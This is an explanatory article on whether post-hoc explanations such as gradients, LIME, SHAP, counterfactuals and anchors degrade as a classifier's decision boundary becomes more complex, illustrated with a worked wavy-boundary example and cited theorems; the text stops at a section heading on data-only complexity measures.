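# Do explanations get worse when a model's decision boundary is more complicated, and how can this be measured?

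## What a decision boundary is and what an explanation says about it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default, or emails into spam and legitimate mail. Machine-learning classifiers learn the sorting rule from examples, and the most accurate ones, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, often learn rules too complex for a person to follow. Researchers have therefore built post-hoc explanation methods, which explain a trained model's output without changing the model. LIME and SHAP are two of the best known. These methods are commonly thought to become less reliable where the classifier's decision boundary is complicated. Testing that view requires knowing what a boundary is and what each method computes.

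Most classifiers compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) denotes the score function by $f$ and defines the class of an input $x$ as the sign of $f(x)$. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the class switches. If the score is continuous, these are the inputs where $f(x)=0$. With two features the boundary is usually a curve, and with more features it is a surface.

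One example will serve throughout:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_2 - A\sin(k x_1), \qquad A = 0.1.$$

Let inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ be uniformly distributed over the rectangle where $x_1$ runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ and $x_2$ from $-1$ to $1$, and let a classifier's boundary be the curve $x_2 = 0.1\sin(kx_1)$. With $k=1$, the boundary is nearly flat, with one wave whose slope never exceeds 0.1. With $k=20$, it has twenty waves, with slopes of up to 2. Both curves stay within 0.1 of the line $x_2=0$, so the two classifiers can disagree only inside a band that holds a tenth of the inputs. Boundary complexity means how far a learned boundary departs from a flat one, and the measure of that departure needs to be stated because different measures can give different results. These two boundaries are equally complex when measured by wave height, but the second is twenty times as complex when measured by maximum slope.

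### How six explanation methods work

The comparisons below all use the input $(0, 0.5)$. Both versions give it a score of 0.5 and put it in the positive class.

A gradient explanation lists the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at a given input. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses the slopes of the predicted class probability, but the same method works for any differentiable score. The sign of each slope indicates whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the output, and its size indicates how fast. In the example, the gradient is $(-Ak\cos(kx_1),\ 1)$. The gradient describes the output only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the input. It is zero wherever the output is locally constant, and Günther and colleagues point out that this is the case almost everywhere for a decision tree.

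LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) was introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It makes many altered copies of the input, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving nearby copies more weight. This simple model, called a surrogate, is usually a linear function of a few features, and its coefficients are the explanation. LIME picks the surrogate $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ as an imitation of $f$ under the weights $\pi_x$ and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated surrogates. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin claim local faithfulness, meaning that the surrogate behaves as the model does near the input, but they concede that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even there. In the example, with unlimited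 samples, no penalty, and weights that fall off as a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the coefficient of $x_1$ is the gradient entry multiplied by $e^{-k^2s^2/2}$, which is an average slope over the neighbourhood. For $k=20$ at the chosen input, the coefficient is $-1.96$ when $s=0.01$ and $-0.27$ when $s=0.1$, so it depends heavily on the width the user chooses.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. For any subset $S$ of the $d$ features, let $v(S)$ be the average score when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others vary. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is the average of what $i$ adds, over all orders in which the features could join:

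$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The SHAP values sum to the difference between the score at $x$ and the average score. At $(0,0.5)$ the average score is 0, fixing $x_1$ alone leaves it at 0, and fixing $x_2$ alone moves it to 0.5. Feature 2 therefore gets 0.5 and feature 1 gets 0. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary models, estimates the values by a weighted linear regression on a sample of subsets.

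Feature ablation is a cruder method that replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and records how much the output changes. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses each feature's mean as the baseline. Because all the other features stay in place, ablation can miss a pair of features that matter only jointly.

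*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes explaining a model's decision with a counterfactual, a changed input that the model puts in another class. For example, a rejected applicant would have received the loan with a somewhat higher income. Günther and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals, the nearest such points, from weak ones, which can be any points of the other class. A strong counterfactual gives the distance from the input to the boundary and guarantees that every closer input has the same class as the original. Practical algorithms search locally and return weak counterfactuals, which don't guarantee this.

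An anchor is an if-then rule that holds for the input and nearly guarantees its class. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines a rule's precision as the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same class as the original input, and its coverage as the share of all inputs that satisfy it. The algorithm starts from an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition with the highest estimated precision until precision has reached a target with high confidence. The target was 0.95 in the paper's experiments. Among rules that reach it, the algorithm selects for wide coverage.

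The table gives the results for both versions of the example, rounded.

| Explanation of the input (0, 0.5) | k = 1 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−0.1, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| LIME coefficients, s = 0.1 | (−0.10, 1) | (−0.27, 1) |
| SHAP values | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Feature ablation, mean baseline | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Strong counterfactual | (0.05, 0.005), distance 0.50 | (0.07, 0.10), distance 0.41 |
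| One valid anchor | x₂ ≥ 0, precision 0.97 | x₂ ≥ 0, precision 0.97 |

The wavy boundary makes the gradient entry for $x_1$ twenty times as large but leaves the SHAP value of $x_1$ unchanged, so whether the explanation changes depends on the method. That SHAP value cannot exceed 0.1 at any input in either version, because SHAP compares the score with an average over the whole rectangle and the waves are only 0.1 high. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that give each feature a number for its importance to one prediction, and argues that all of them depend on assumptions. These include what an absent feature means, which reference the prediction is compared with, and which neighbourhood counts as local. The survey also warns against interpreting attributions as causal effects, because that would require assumptions about how the data arose.

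The methods also differ in whether they depend on the boundary. Gradients and SHAP normally use the score, whereas anchors and counterfactuals use only the class labels. A score can be wavy while its boundary is straight. For example, in the score $g = x_2\,(1+0.5\sin(20x_1))$, the bracket is always positive, so the class depends only on the sign of $x_2$ and the boundary is the line $x_2=0$. Yet the gradient of $g$ at $(0,0.5)$ is $(5,1)$, with a larger first entry than the wavy boundary produced. For score-based methods, "complicated boundary" is often shorthand for "complicated score function near the input", but either can occur without the other.

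### Four meanings of "difficulty"

People use "difficulty" or "complexity" to refer to four different things, any of which can be high while another is low. Data difficulty is how hard the classes in a dataset are to separate, measured without the model under study. Model capacity is the range of functions that a model family can represent. Boundary complexity is a property of one trained model, and distance to the boundary is a property of one input to that model.

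Capacity and learned complexity are the easiest to confuse. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, call them expressive capacity and effective complexity, and separate them with the family $ax^2+bx+c$. The family can express any quadratic, but if training ends at $a=0$, $b=1$, $c=1$, the learned function is the straight line $x+1$. If $\mathrm{EMC}(h)$ is the effective complexity of one function $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$, the capacity of the family is the upper limit

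$$\sup\{\mathrm{EMC}(h) : h\in\mathcal{H}\}.$$

The type and size of a model determine the range of complexity available to it, and the training data and optimisation procedure determine where in that range the trained model falls. Hu and colleagues report that several studies found trained networks well below the maximum complexity available to them. In the wavy example, a model family that allows every $k$ from 0 to 20 has the capacity for twenty waves, but training on data from the $k=1$ version may still produce only one. Comparisons between "a simple model" and "a complex model" are usually comparisons of capacity, which don't show how different the two learned boundaries are.

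Data difficulty differs from model capacity. Two well-separated clusters are easy to classify, even if the network trained on them is large enough to represent a far more complicated boundary than they require. Data difficulty also differs from boundary complexity when labels are noisy. Suppose the true rule is the sign of $x_2$ and an annotator flips 30% of the labels at random. No classifier can then expect to match more than 70% of fresh labels, so the data are hard by error rate, but the best boundary is still a straight line. Logistic regression, whose boundary is always flat, will learn something close to that line, while a flexible network may bend its boundary around the flipped points. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) recounts an experiment in which standard image-recognition networks easily fitted randomly assigned labels,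 even when noise replaced the images. The same dataset can therefore yield a flat boundary or a ragged one, depending on the model and how long it trains.

An input's distance from the boundary varies within a single model, so it can vary independently of each of the other three properties. The input $(0, 0.9)$ lies about 0.8 from the boundary with twenty waves, while $(0, 0.01)$ lies almost on the nearly flat one. In the noisy dataset, $(0, 0.9)$ is far from the straight boundary although 30% of its neighbours carry the wrong label. Logistic regression has low capacity but still has borderline inputs wherever its boundary runs through the data. Closeness to the boundary can itself affect explanations. The inventors of anchors note that boundary cases may need longer rules, so someone who finds longer anchors in one dataset than in another may have sampled more borderline inputs from the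 first, even if both boundaries are equally simple.

### The claim as a chain

In the common view, data difficulty, model capacity and the training procedure shape the learned boundary, and the boundary's shape then affects the quality of the explanation. Pereira and colleagues suggested something similar after a benchmark on 32 datasets. In their view, explanation quality depends more on the complexity of a model's decision boundaries, which the dataset influences, than on predictive performance. They compared explanation metrics with predictive performance and the number of features, so their claim about the boundary is an interpretation of the results.

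A hand-written function such as the wavy example bears only on the second link. Its boundary is known exactly, and an experimenter can vary $k$ while holding everything else fixed, but because the function wasn't trained, it can't show which boundaries real data and real models produce. Mathematical results of the kind Günther and colleagues prove also bear on the second link, but they concern how much an explanation narrows down a whole class of candidate functions. Günther and colleagues deliberately do not define complexity for an individual function. The two versions of the example can belong to the same class, so a theorem about that class does not rank one above the other.

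Experiments that vary the dataset or model family and measure the trained models' boundaries provide evidence about the first link. If they also score the explanations, they can address both links. Many experiments don't measure the boundary and instead relate the dataset or model family directly to explanation scores, so their results can include effects that don't involve the boundary. For example, the number of features can affect the scores directly. The widest dataset in the 2026 benchmark has 1,776 features, and Kernel SHAP ran there with 200 samples, too few for an ordinary regression to determine that many coefficients, however flat the boundary. The entropy of attributions, a common score for how widely an explanation spreads importance, also has a maximum that rises with the number of features, because importance can be spread across more of them.

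Comparing explanations for different inputs to a single trained model can show whether they change near the boundary or where it bends sharply. But the data, the model's capacity and the overall boundary are the same for every input, so this comparison can't show whether a model with a more complicated boundary gets worse explanations overall. Testing that requires at least two models, and inputs at matched distances from their boundaries.

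## Why a complicated boundary should make explanations less reliable

There are three arguments for expecting worse explanations where a boundary is complicated. The approximation argument is that a simple account can't fit a complicated function over any useful distance. The instability argument is that explanations will change sharply between nearly identical inputs. The information argument is that a reader learns little from an explanation of a model that could be arbitrarily complicated. All three start from the score function, or from the set of functions the model might be computing, so each needs an extra premise to support a conclusion about the boundary.

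### The approximation argument

Many explanation methods approximate the model near one input, usually with a linear function. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and plain gradients, work this way and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. The argument for less reliable explanations is that a linear function fits badly where the model's score curves, and that the score curves more when the decision boundary is complicated.

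The claim about bending has a proof. Suppose the gradient of the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so that $L$ limits the curvature. Take the linear function that has the same value and gradient as the score at $x$. At any point $y$ within distance $r$ of $x$, the error of this tangent satisfies

$$\bigl|f(y)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)^{\top}(y-x)\bigr| \le \frac{L\,r^2}{2}.$$

Günther and colleagues derive the bound by following the straight path from $x$ to $y$. A fraction $t$ of the way along a path of length $r$, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most $Ltr$. Adding up these differences along the path gives a bound of $Lr^2 \int_0^1 t\,dt = \frac{1}{2}Lr^2$.

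The score in the wavy example bends only in the $x_1$ direction, and $L = Ak^2$, which is 0.1 for $k=1$ and 40 for $k=20$. Twenty times as many waves therefore make the score bend 400 times as sharply. At $r=0.1$ the bound is 0.0005 for $k=1$ and 0.2 for $k=20$, and an error of 0.2 is large next to a score of 0.5. The actual worst error within that radius is fairly close to the bound. For inputs directly above a crest of the boundary, it is 0.0005 for $k=1$ and 0.14 for $k=20$.

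LIME can do better than the tangent because it fits its line to a whole neighbourhood. At the input $(0, 0.5)$, with $k=20$ and bell-curve weights of width 0.1, the tangent has a root-mean-square error of 0.185 and LIME has 0.065. But a line that leaves out $x_1$ would have an error of 0.071, so LIME beats the tangent here mainly by almost leaving out $x_1$. No other linear function does better under the same weights. With $k=1$, LIME's error is 0.00004.

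The bound matters much less for SHAP. Kernel SHAP's neighbourhood consists of copies of the input with some features treated as absent, and these copies can lie far from the input. Günther and colleagues cite a known result that when a score is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's SHAP value is exactly its function's value minus that function's average. The wavy score is such a sum, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $-A\sin(kx_1)$, which is exactly the wave's contribution at that input for any $k$. Scores are harder for SHAP to summarise when features interact, for example through a product.

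Many widely used models have no finite $L$. A decision tree's score jumps at its splits. A neural network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, has a score made of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps where two pieces meet. The tangent is exact inside a piece but can be very inaccurate outside it. For these models, the argument has to be based on the sizes of the pieces and the jumps.

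Even where $L$ exists, the size of the error depends on a radius that the user chooses. With $k=20$, shrinking the radius from 0.1 to 0.005 brings the bound back to 0.0005. The gradient at $(0, 0.5)$ is just as correct for $k=20$ as for $k=1$, but it stays accurate over a region with one twentieth of the radius. That region has 1/400 of the area with two features, and about one ten-trillionth of the volume with ten features and the same ratio of radii. In the approximation argument, therefore, a more complicated boundary shrinks the region where an explanation is accurate, and errors arise when someone applies the explanation outside that region.

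Comparing $L$ between models also requires a common scale. Multiplying a score by 100 multiplies $L$ by 100 and leaves every predicted class unchanged.

### The instability argument

Suppose two patients have the same symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis from a model. A clinician would expect the same factors to have led to both diagnoses. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to motivate the premise that similar inputs should get similar explanations. The rest of the argument is that explanations depend on how the model's score behaves near the input, and that a complicated boundary makes this behaviour change over short distances.

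The wavy example shows the effect at $(0, 0.5)$ and $(0.157, 0.5)$, which are half a wave apart when $k=20$.

| | Score at (0, 0.5) | Score at (0.157, 0.5) | Gradient at (0, 0.5) | Gradient at (0.157, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | (−0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) |
| k = 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (−2, 1) | (2, 1) |

With $k=20$, the two inputs have nearly identical scores, yet the attribution for the most important feature changes sign. With a width of 0.1, LIME's coefficient for $x_1$ also changes sign, from −0.27 to 0.27. The SHAP values are $(0, 0.5)$ at both inputs, to three decimal places.

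For gradients, the instability and approximation arguments are closely related, because the constant $L$ limits both the error of the tangent and how fast the gradient can change. Between these two inputs the gradient changes by 4 over a distance of 0.157, or about 25 per unit, which is within the limit of 40. Measuring both tangent error and gradient instability in a model therefore mostly measures its curvature twice.

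For SHAP and related methods, Khan and colleagues prove a link between the smoothness of the model and the stability of its explanations. They define the astuteness of an explanation method as the probability that two nearby inputs get similarly close explanations. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions at $x$, astuteness is

$$A_{r,\lambda} = \Pr\bigl[\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_p \le \lambda\,\|x-x'\|_p \;\big|\; \|x-x'\|_p \le r\,\bigr],$$

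where $x$ and $x'$ come from the data distribution and $p$ picks the type of distance ($p=2$ is ordinary straight-line distance). The matching property of the model is probabilistic Lipschitzness. A score has this property with constant $M$ if, for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the pairs within distance $r$, the two scores differ by at most $M$ times the distance between the inputs. The theorem for SHAP is that astuteness is then at least $1-\beta$ for

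$$\lambda = 2\,d^{1/p}M,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$.

The proof compares the SHAP formula at two nearby inputs. Each term is the score with feature $i$ present minus the score with it absent. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each score by at most $M$ times the distance, so their difference changes by at most twice that. The weights in the formula sum to 1, so the same limit holds for the feature's whole SHAP value. Combining the $d$ features multiplies the limit by $d^{1/p}$. Khan and colleagues prove similar theorems for feature ablation and for RISE, a method that averages the effect of a feature's presence. In their experiments, smoother models also had steadier explanations.

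In the wavy example, the steepest slope is about 1.0 for $k=1$ and 2.2 for $k=20$. With straight-line distance, the theorem gives $\lambda = 2.8$ and $\lambda = 6.3$, respectively. The SHAP values change by at most 1 and 2 per unit of distance, so the guarantee holds in both cases, and $\lambda$ is much larger than it needs to be. The guarantee also loosens as features are added. With 100 features, $\lambda$ is $20M$, even if the score is as smooth as before.

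One weakness of the proof is that the version of SHAP Khan and colleagues analyse sets absent features to zero, which may produce inputs unlike any real data. A score that is smooth between real inputs may not be smooth at these inputs. The theorem accounts for this through $\beta$, which approaches $\alpha$ only under a condition on how rarely the data contain exact zeros.

The theorem guarantees stable explanations for smooth scores, but it does not show that rough scores must have unstable ones. For SHAP, part of this converse follows because an input's SHAP values sum to its score minus the average score. If two neighbouring inputs have very different scores, the absolute differences between their SHAP values must add up to at least the difference in scores.

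However, $M$ measures how steep the score is, and a steep score can have a flat boundary. The model $f = 100x_1$ on the same rectangle is linear, with gradient $(100, 0)$ everywhere, but the SHAP value of $x_1$ changes by 100 per unit of distance. For nearby pairs and $\lambda=10$, SHAP's astuteness on this model is about 0.06. Gradients can be unstable even when the score isn't steep. If the waves in the earlier example had height 0.001 and $k=1000$, their slope would never exceed 1, but the first entry of the gradient would swing from −1 to 1 within a distance of about 0.003. Steepness controls the stability of SHAP values and curvature controls the stability of gradients, so a single measure of "smoothness" can't predict both.

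Explanations can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to the shape of the boundary. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. If two features are interchangeable, either can rank higher depending on the training run. The result covers Lasso, a linear method that can give one feature of a correlated pair all the weight and set the other's coefficient to zero. A Lasso classifier has a flat boundary, so unstable rankings don't prove that a boundary is complicated. The preprint also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It concerns feature importance over a whole model and how it changes between training runs, whereas Khan and colleagues compare explanations for different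 inputs to one model.

### The information argument

An explanation can be faithful and stable but still useless. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that repeats the model's score. It depends on the model and is perfectly accurate, but the reader already knew the score. They therefore ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be.

Suppose a reader knows in advance that the score function belongs to some set $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. The reader then learns the score at $x_0$. The functions in $\mathcal{F}$ that agree with this score form a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Next the reader sees the explanation at $x_0$. The functions that agree with both the score and the explanation form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

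$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

Here $R_n$ is Rademacher complexity, a standard measure from learning theory of how well a set of functions can fit random noise:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1)+\cdots+\sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

To compute it, we draw $n$ random inputs and toss a coin for each, recording $\sigma_i = 1$ or $-1$. We then find the function in the set with the highest mean of score times $\sigma_i$, and average that highest mean over many draws. A set with only one function has complexity 0, because the coin tosses are independent of the function's scores. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the maximum complexity is 1, which a set reaches when it contains, for every sequence of tosses, a function whose scores equal the $\sigma_i$. The set that contains just the two constant functions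 1 and −1 has complexity 0.375 for $n=4$.

Under this measure, an explanation can rule out some functions and still be uninformative. If the model is a three-level tree, its gradient at a typical input is zero, which rules out only the trees with a split exactly at that input. The remaining trees can fit noise just as well, so the explanation is not informative. For a linear model, the score and the gradient at one input determine the whole function, so the complexity of the remaining set drops to 0.

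One of the main results is that gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with scores between −1 and 1. The proof is short:

1. Draw $n$ inputs and their coins, and take any function $g$ that has the same score as $f$ at $x_0$.
2. With probability 1, none of the inputs is exactly $x_0$, so there is a small ball around $x_0$ that contains none of them.
3. Build a new function that equals $f$ in the inner half of the ball, equals $g$ outside the ball, and joins the two smoothly in between.
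4. The new function has the same gradient as $f$ at $x_0$ and the same scores as $g$ at all $n$ inputs.

The functions can therefore still match the coins in every way they could before the explanation, so the complexity hasn't fallen. The proof works because a differentiable function can change arbitrarily fast within an arbitrarily small ball. Limiting the steepness of the functions doesn't prevent this on its own. Gradients become informative when the rate at which they can change is also limited, by the constant $L$ from the approximation argument.

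Günther and colleagues prove corresponding results for the other methods.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or a polynomial of any degree | a function with limited slope and curvature, or a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP values | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
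| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | (no such result) | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function with limited slope if the reader also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | (no such result) | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

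The SHAP result is more surprising than the one for gradients, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour across much of the input space. The result holds because SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can fit the coins with tiny regions that avoid all those inputs and hardly affect the average. The result holds even for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers the contributions of such functions exactly, but its accuracy at one input doesn't limit what the model does at others.

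Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals stay reliable however complicated the boundary is, because they guarantee that the model assigns the same class to every input in a region. The anchors and counterfactuals that practical algorithms return usually lack this guarantee.

Besides complexity, dependence between features can make SHAP values uninformative. Günther and colleagues construct a case with two features that are always equal, so all the data lie on a diagonal line. The model is constant on each cell of a known grid and has an average score of 0. The usual version of SHAP mixes feature values from different inputs, so it uses the model's scores at points far from the diagonal. Changing those scores can change the SHAP values without changing any prediction on real data.

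#### What a reader knows about the model

These theorems are about a set of possible functions, so even a simple model can have an uninformative explanation. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with "noisy linear" functions, which are differentiable and stay within a small distance of some linear function. Gradients are not informative on this set, even if the model is exactly linear, because the reader can't rule out small, steep waves. Both versions of the wavy example belong to such a set if the permitted distance is slightly more than 0.1.

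The effect can be measured in the example. Suppose a reader knows the score at $(0, 0.5)$, the gradient there and a limit $L$ on the curvature. The tangent bound guarantees a positive score within distance $r$ as long as

$$f(x_0) - \|\nabla f(x_0)\|\,r - \frac{L\,r^2}{2} > 0.$$

| Actual model | Curvature limit known to the reader | Class guaranteed within | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
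| k = 1 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| k = 1 | 40 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| k = 20 | 40 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

For the simple model, the guaranteed distance falls from 0.49 to 0.13 if the reader knows only the looser limit. Switching to the wavy model reduces it slightly further, to 0.11, so most of the loss in this example comes from the reader not knowing the tighter limit.

All three rows are informative under the formal definition, but Günther and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how much a reader learns. A curvature limit of zero allows only linear functions, and an infinite limit allows every differentiable function. Günther and colleagues leave open which limits in between allow useful explanations. They started from the conjecture that a function with useful explanations at every input must itself be simple, and they describe their theorems as a first version of it. The theorems support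 the weaker claim that an explanation is informative only if something other than the explanation rules out very complicated models.

Günther and colleagues defend judging an explanation of one decision by what it reveals about other inputs. They argue that every practical method examines the model at other inputs too, so its results necessarily restrict what the model can be. This doesn't fully address narrow questions. If a loan applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would raise the score, the gradient gives the right answer for a small enough increase, whatever set the model belongs to. But without a known limit on the model's curvature, nobody can tell from the gradient how small the increase has to be.

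#### Attesting that an explanation is stable

The developer of a model can supply the missing knowledge. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as a triple $(\mathcal{E}(f,x_0), r, \delta)$, made up of the explanation, a radius $r$, and a guarantee that between any two inputs within $r$ of $x_0$ the explanation changes by at most $\delta$ times the distance between them. For gradients, the guarantee is a local limit on curvature. They prove that locally stable gradients are informative even on the set of all differentiable functions with limited slope, where plain gradients are not.

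At $(0, 0.5)$ with a radius of 0.1, an honest developer would have to report $\delta = 0.01$ for $k=1$ and $\delta = 40$ for $k=20$. Readers could then see that the gradient for $k=1$ is good for the whole neighbourhood and the gradient for $k=20$ is not. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) develops this idea into a card that accompanies a SHAP or counterfactual explanation. For counterfactuals, the card includes a "region of stability".

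The remedy depends on the promise being true. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries that outside auditors, or groups of users, need to check a model's decisions and explanations for consistency when they can only query the model. A promise about every pair of inputs in a region is also difficult to check from a finite sample, because a narrow wave can fall between the sampled inputs. A developer with access to the model's internals may be able to prove a limit on its curvature, which an outsider can't do from queries alone.

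### Whether the boundary is the right culprit

The approximation and instability arguments depend on the premise that a complicated boundary goes with a complicated score. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_2\,e^{3x_1}.$$

As with the earlier score $x_2\,(1+0.5\sin(20x_1))$, the boundary is the flat line $x_2=0$, and changing $x_1$ never changes the class. But the gradient is $(3x_2e^{3x_1},\ e^{3x_1})$, which equals $(1.5, 1)$ at $(0, 0.5)$, so $x_1$ ranks first. The curvature at that input is 6, sixty times the maximum for the wavy score with $k=1$, even though the wavy score's boundary isn't flat. Each input gets the same class from this score as from the plain score $x_2$, and the next table compares the two.

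| Explanation of (0, 0.5) | Score x₂ | Score x₂ exp(3x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| LIME coefficients, s = 0.1 | (0, 1) | (1.57, 1.05) |
| SHAP values of the score | (0, 0.5) | (−164.1, 164.6) |
| SHAP values of the class, coded as 1 or −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Strong counterfactual | (0, 0), distance 0.5 | (0, 0), distance 0.5 |
| One valid anchor | x₂ ≥ 0, precision 1 | x₂ ≥ 0, precision 1 |

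The SHAP values are huge because the score grows very large on the right side of the rectangle, and SHAP compares this input with an average that includes that side. Every explanation that uses the score differs between the columns, while those that use only the class are the same. The score-based results are still correct, because increasing $x_1$ does raise the second score, but it doesn't bring any input closer to a change of class.

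A short calculation shows how much the boundary determines. Multiplying a score $f$ by a smooth positive function $h$ leaves the boundary where it was and changes the gradient to

$$\nabla(hf) = h\,\nabla f + f\,\nabla h.$$

On the boundary $f=0$, so the last term vanishes and the gradient keeps its direction. A nonzero gradient there is perpendicular to the boundary. Away from the boundary, the last term can be anything because $h$ can have any slope, so we can choose $h$ to give any gradient at $(0, 0.5)$ without moving the boundary. For example, multiplying the wavy score with $k=20$ by $e^{4x_1}$ changes its gradient there from $(-2,1)$ to $(0,1)$. The plain score $x_2$ has the same gradient, so this gradient alone can't distinguish the wavy boundary from a straight line.

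The premise does hold for inputs on the boundary. At $(0,0)$ and $(0.157,0)$, the directions perpendicular to the boundary with twenty waves are $(-2,1)$ and $(2,1)$, which are 127 degrees apart. Any differentiable score with that boundary and a non-zero gradient must have gradients along those directions at these points. With $k=1$, the directions differ by less than a tenth of a degree. If the score's curvature is at most $L$, some of this effect extends beyond the boundary, because the gradient at distance $r$ differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most $Lr$. A bent boundary therefore forces gradient explanations to vary for borderline inputs, but its influence weakens with distance.

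Some methods are designed to explain the boundary directly. *ABLE* (2025) describes a method that generates pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary, near the input being explained, and trains a simple local model on them. The paper reports better fidelity and stability than with random sampling. A perfect method of this kind would give $x_1$ no weight for the score $x_2e^{3x_1}$, and with the twenty-wave boundary its weights would depend on which part of a wave the pairs straddled. Günther and colleagues also cite work by Davin Hill and co-authors in which the uncertainty of an attribution grows with the geometric complexity of the boundary. A complicated boundary is therefore a much more plausible cause of unreliable explanations for methods like these than for gradients or SHAP values of the score.

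### When a changing explanation is correct

A change in the explanation isn't always a defect, although the instability argument assumes it is. In the wavy example, the gradient changes because the effect of $x_1$ on the score changes. With $k=20$, a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the score at $(0,0.5)$ and raises it at $(0.157,0.5)$. A gradient explanation that was the same at both inputs would be wrong for at least one of them.

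Whether the change harms a user depends on the size of the step the user has in mind, because the explanation of the wavy model ($k=20$) is correct for small steps but misleading for larger ones. At $(0,0.5)$, the gradient for $k=20$ predicts that increasing $x_1$ by 0.01 will lower the score by 0.02, and the score actually falls by 0.0199. For an increase of 0.157, it predicts a fall of 0.31, but the score hardly changes. For $k=1$, the same larger step gives a predicted fall of 0.0157 and an actual fall of 0.0156.

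Smoothing makes explanations steadier but less faithful to the original model. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah et al., 2025) traces the rapid variation in a network's gradients to sharp changes in the network itself. It measures how far a smoothed substitute departs from the original network by comparing the amount of rapid variation in the two. The wavy example has the same trade-off. At $(0,0.5)$, LIME's coefficient of −0.27 for $x_1$ is the exact slope of a smoothed score, whose waves are 0.0135 high instead of 0.1. This coefficient is a better guide to the broad trend but a worse guide to what the model does when $x_1$ changes by 0.01.

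This reply to the instability argument is convincing about accuracy at a single input, but it is less useful to the clinician with two similar patients, who wants a reason that applies to both. If the model's true local behaviour differs between the patients, no single gradient can provide that reason.

For some questions, correct explanations must change abruptly between similar inputs even when the boundary is very simple. Suppose a model accepts applicants only if $x_1$ is below −1 or above 1, so that its boundary consists of two parallel lines. The smallest change that would get an applicant at −0.01 accepted is to lower $x_1$, but for an applicant at 0.01 it is to raise $x_1$. The correct advice reverses over a distance of 0.02. If the two answers were averaged to make the explanations more stable, both applicants would be advised to leave $x_1$ unchanged, and both would stay rejected.

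## How to measure the complexity of a boundary

By length, the boundary with twenty waves is only about 1.7 times as complicated as the boundary with one wave. Slope and curvature give much larger ratios. The choice of measure also depends on what the experimenter has. Some measures need only a labelled dataset, some need a trained model, and a few describe the boundary near a single input.

### Measures that need only the data

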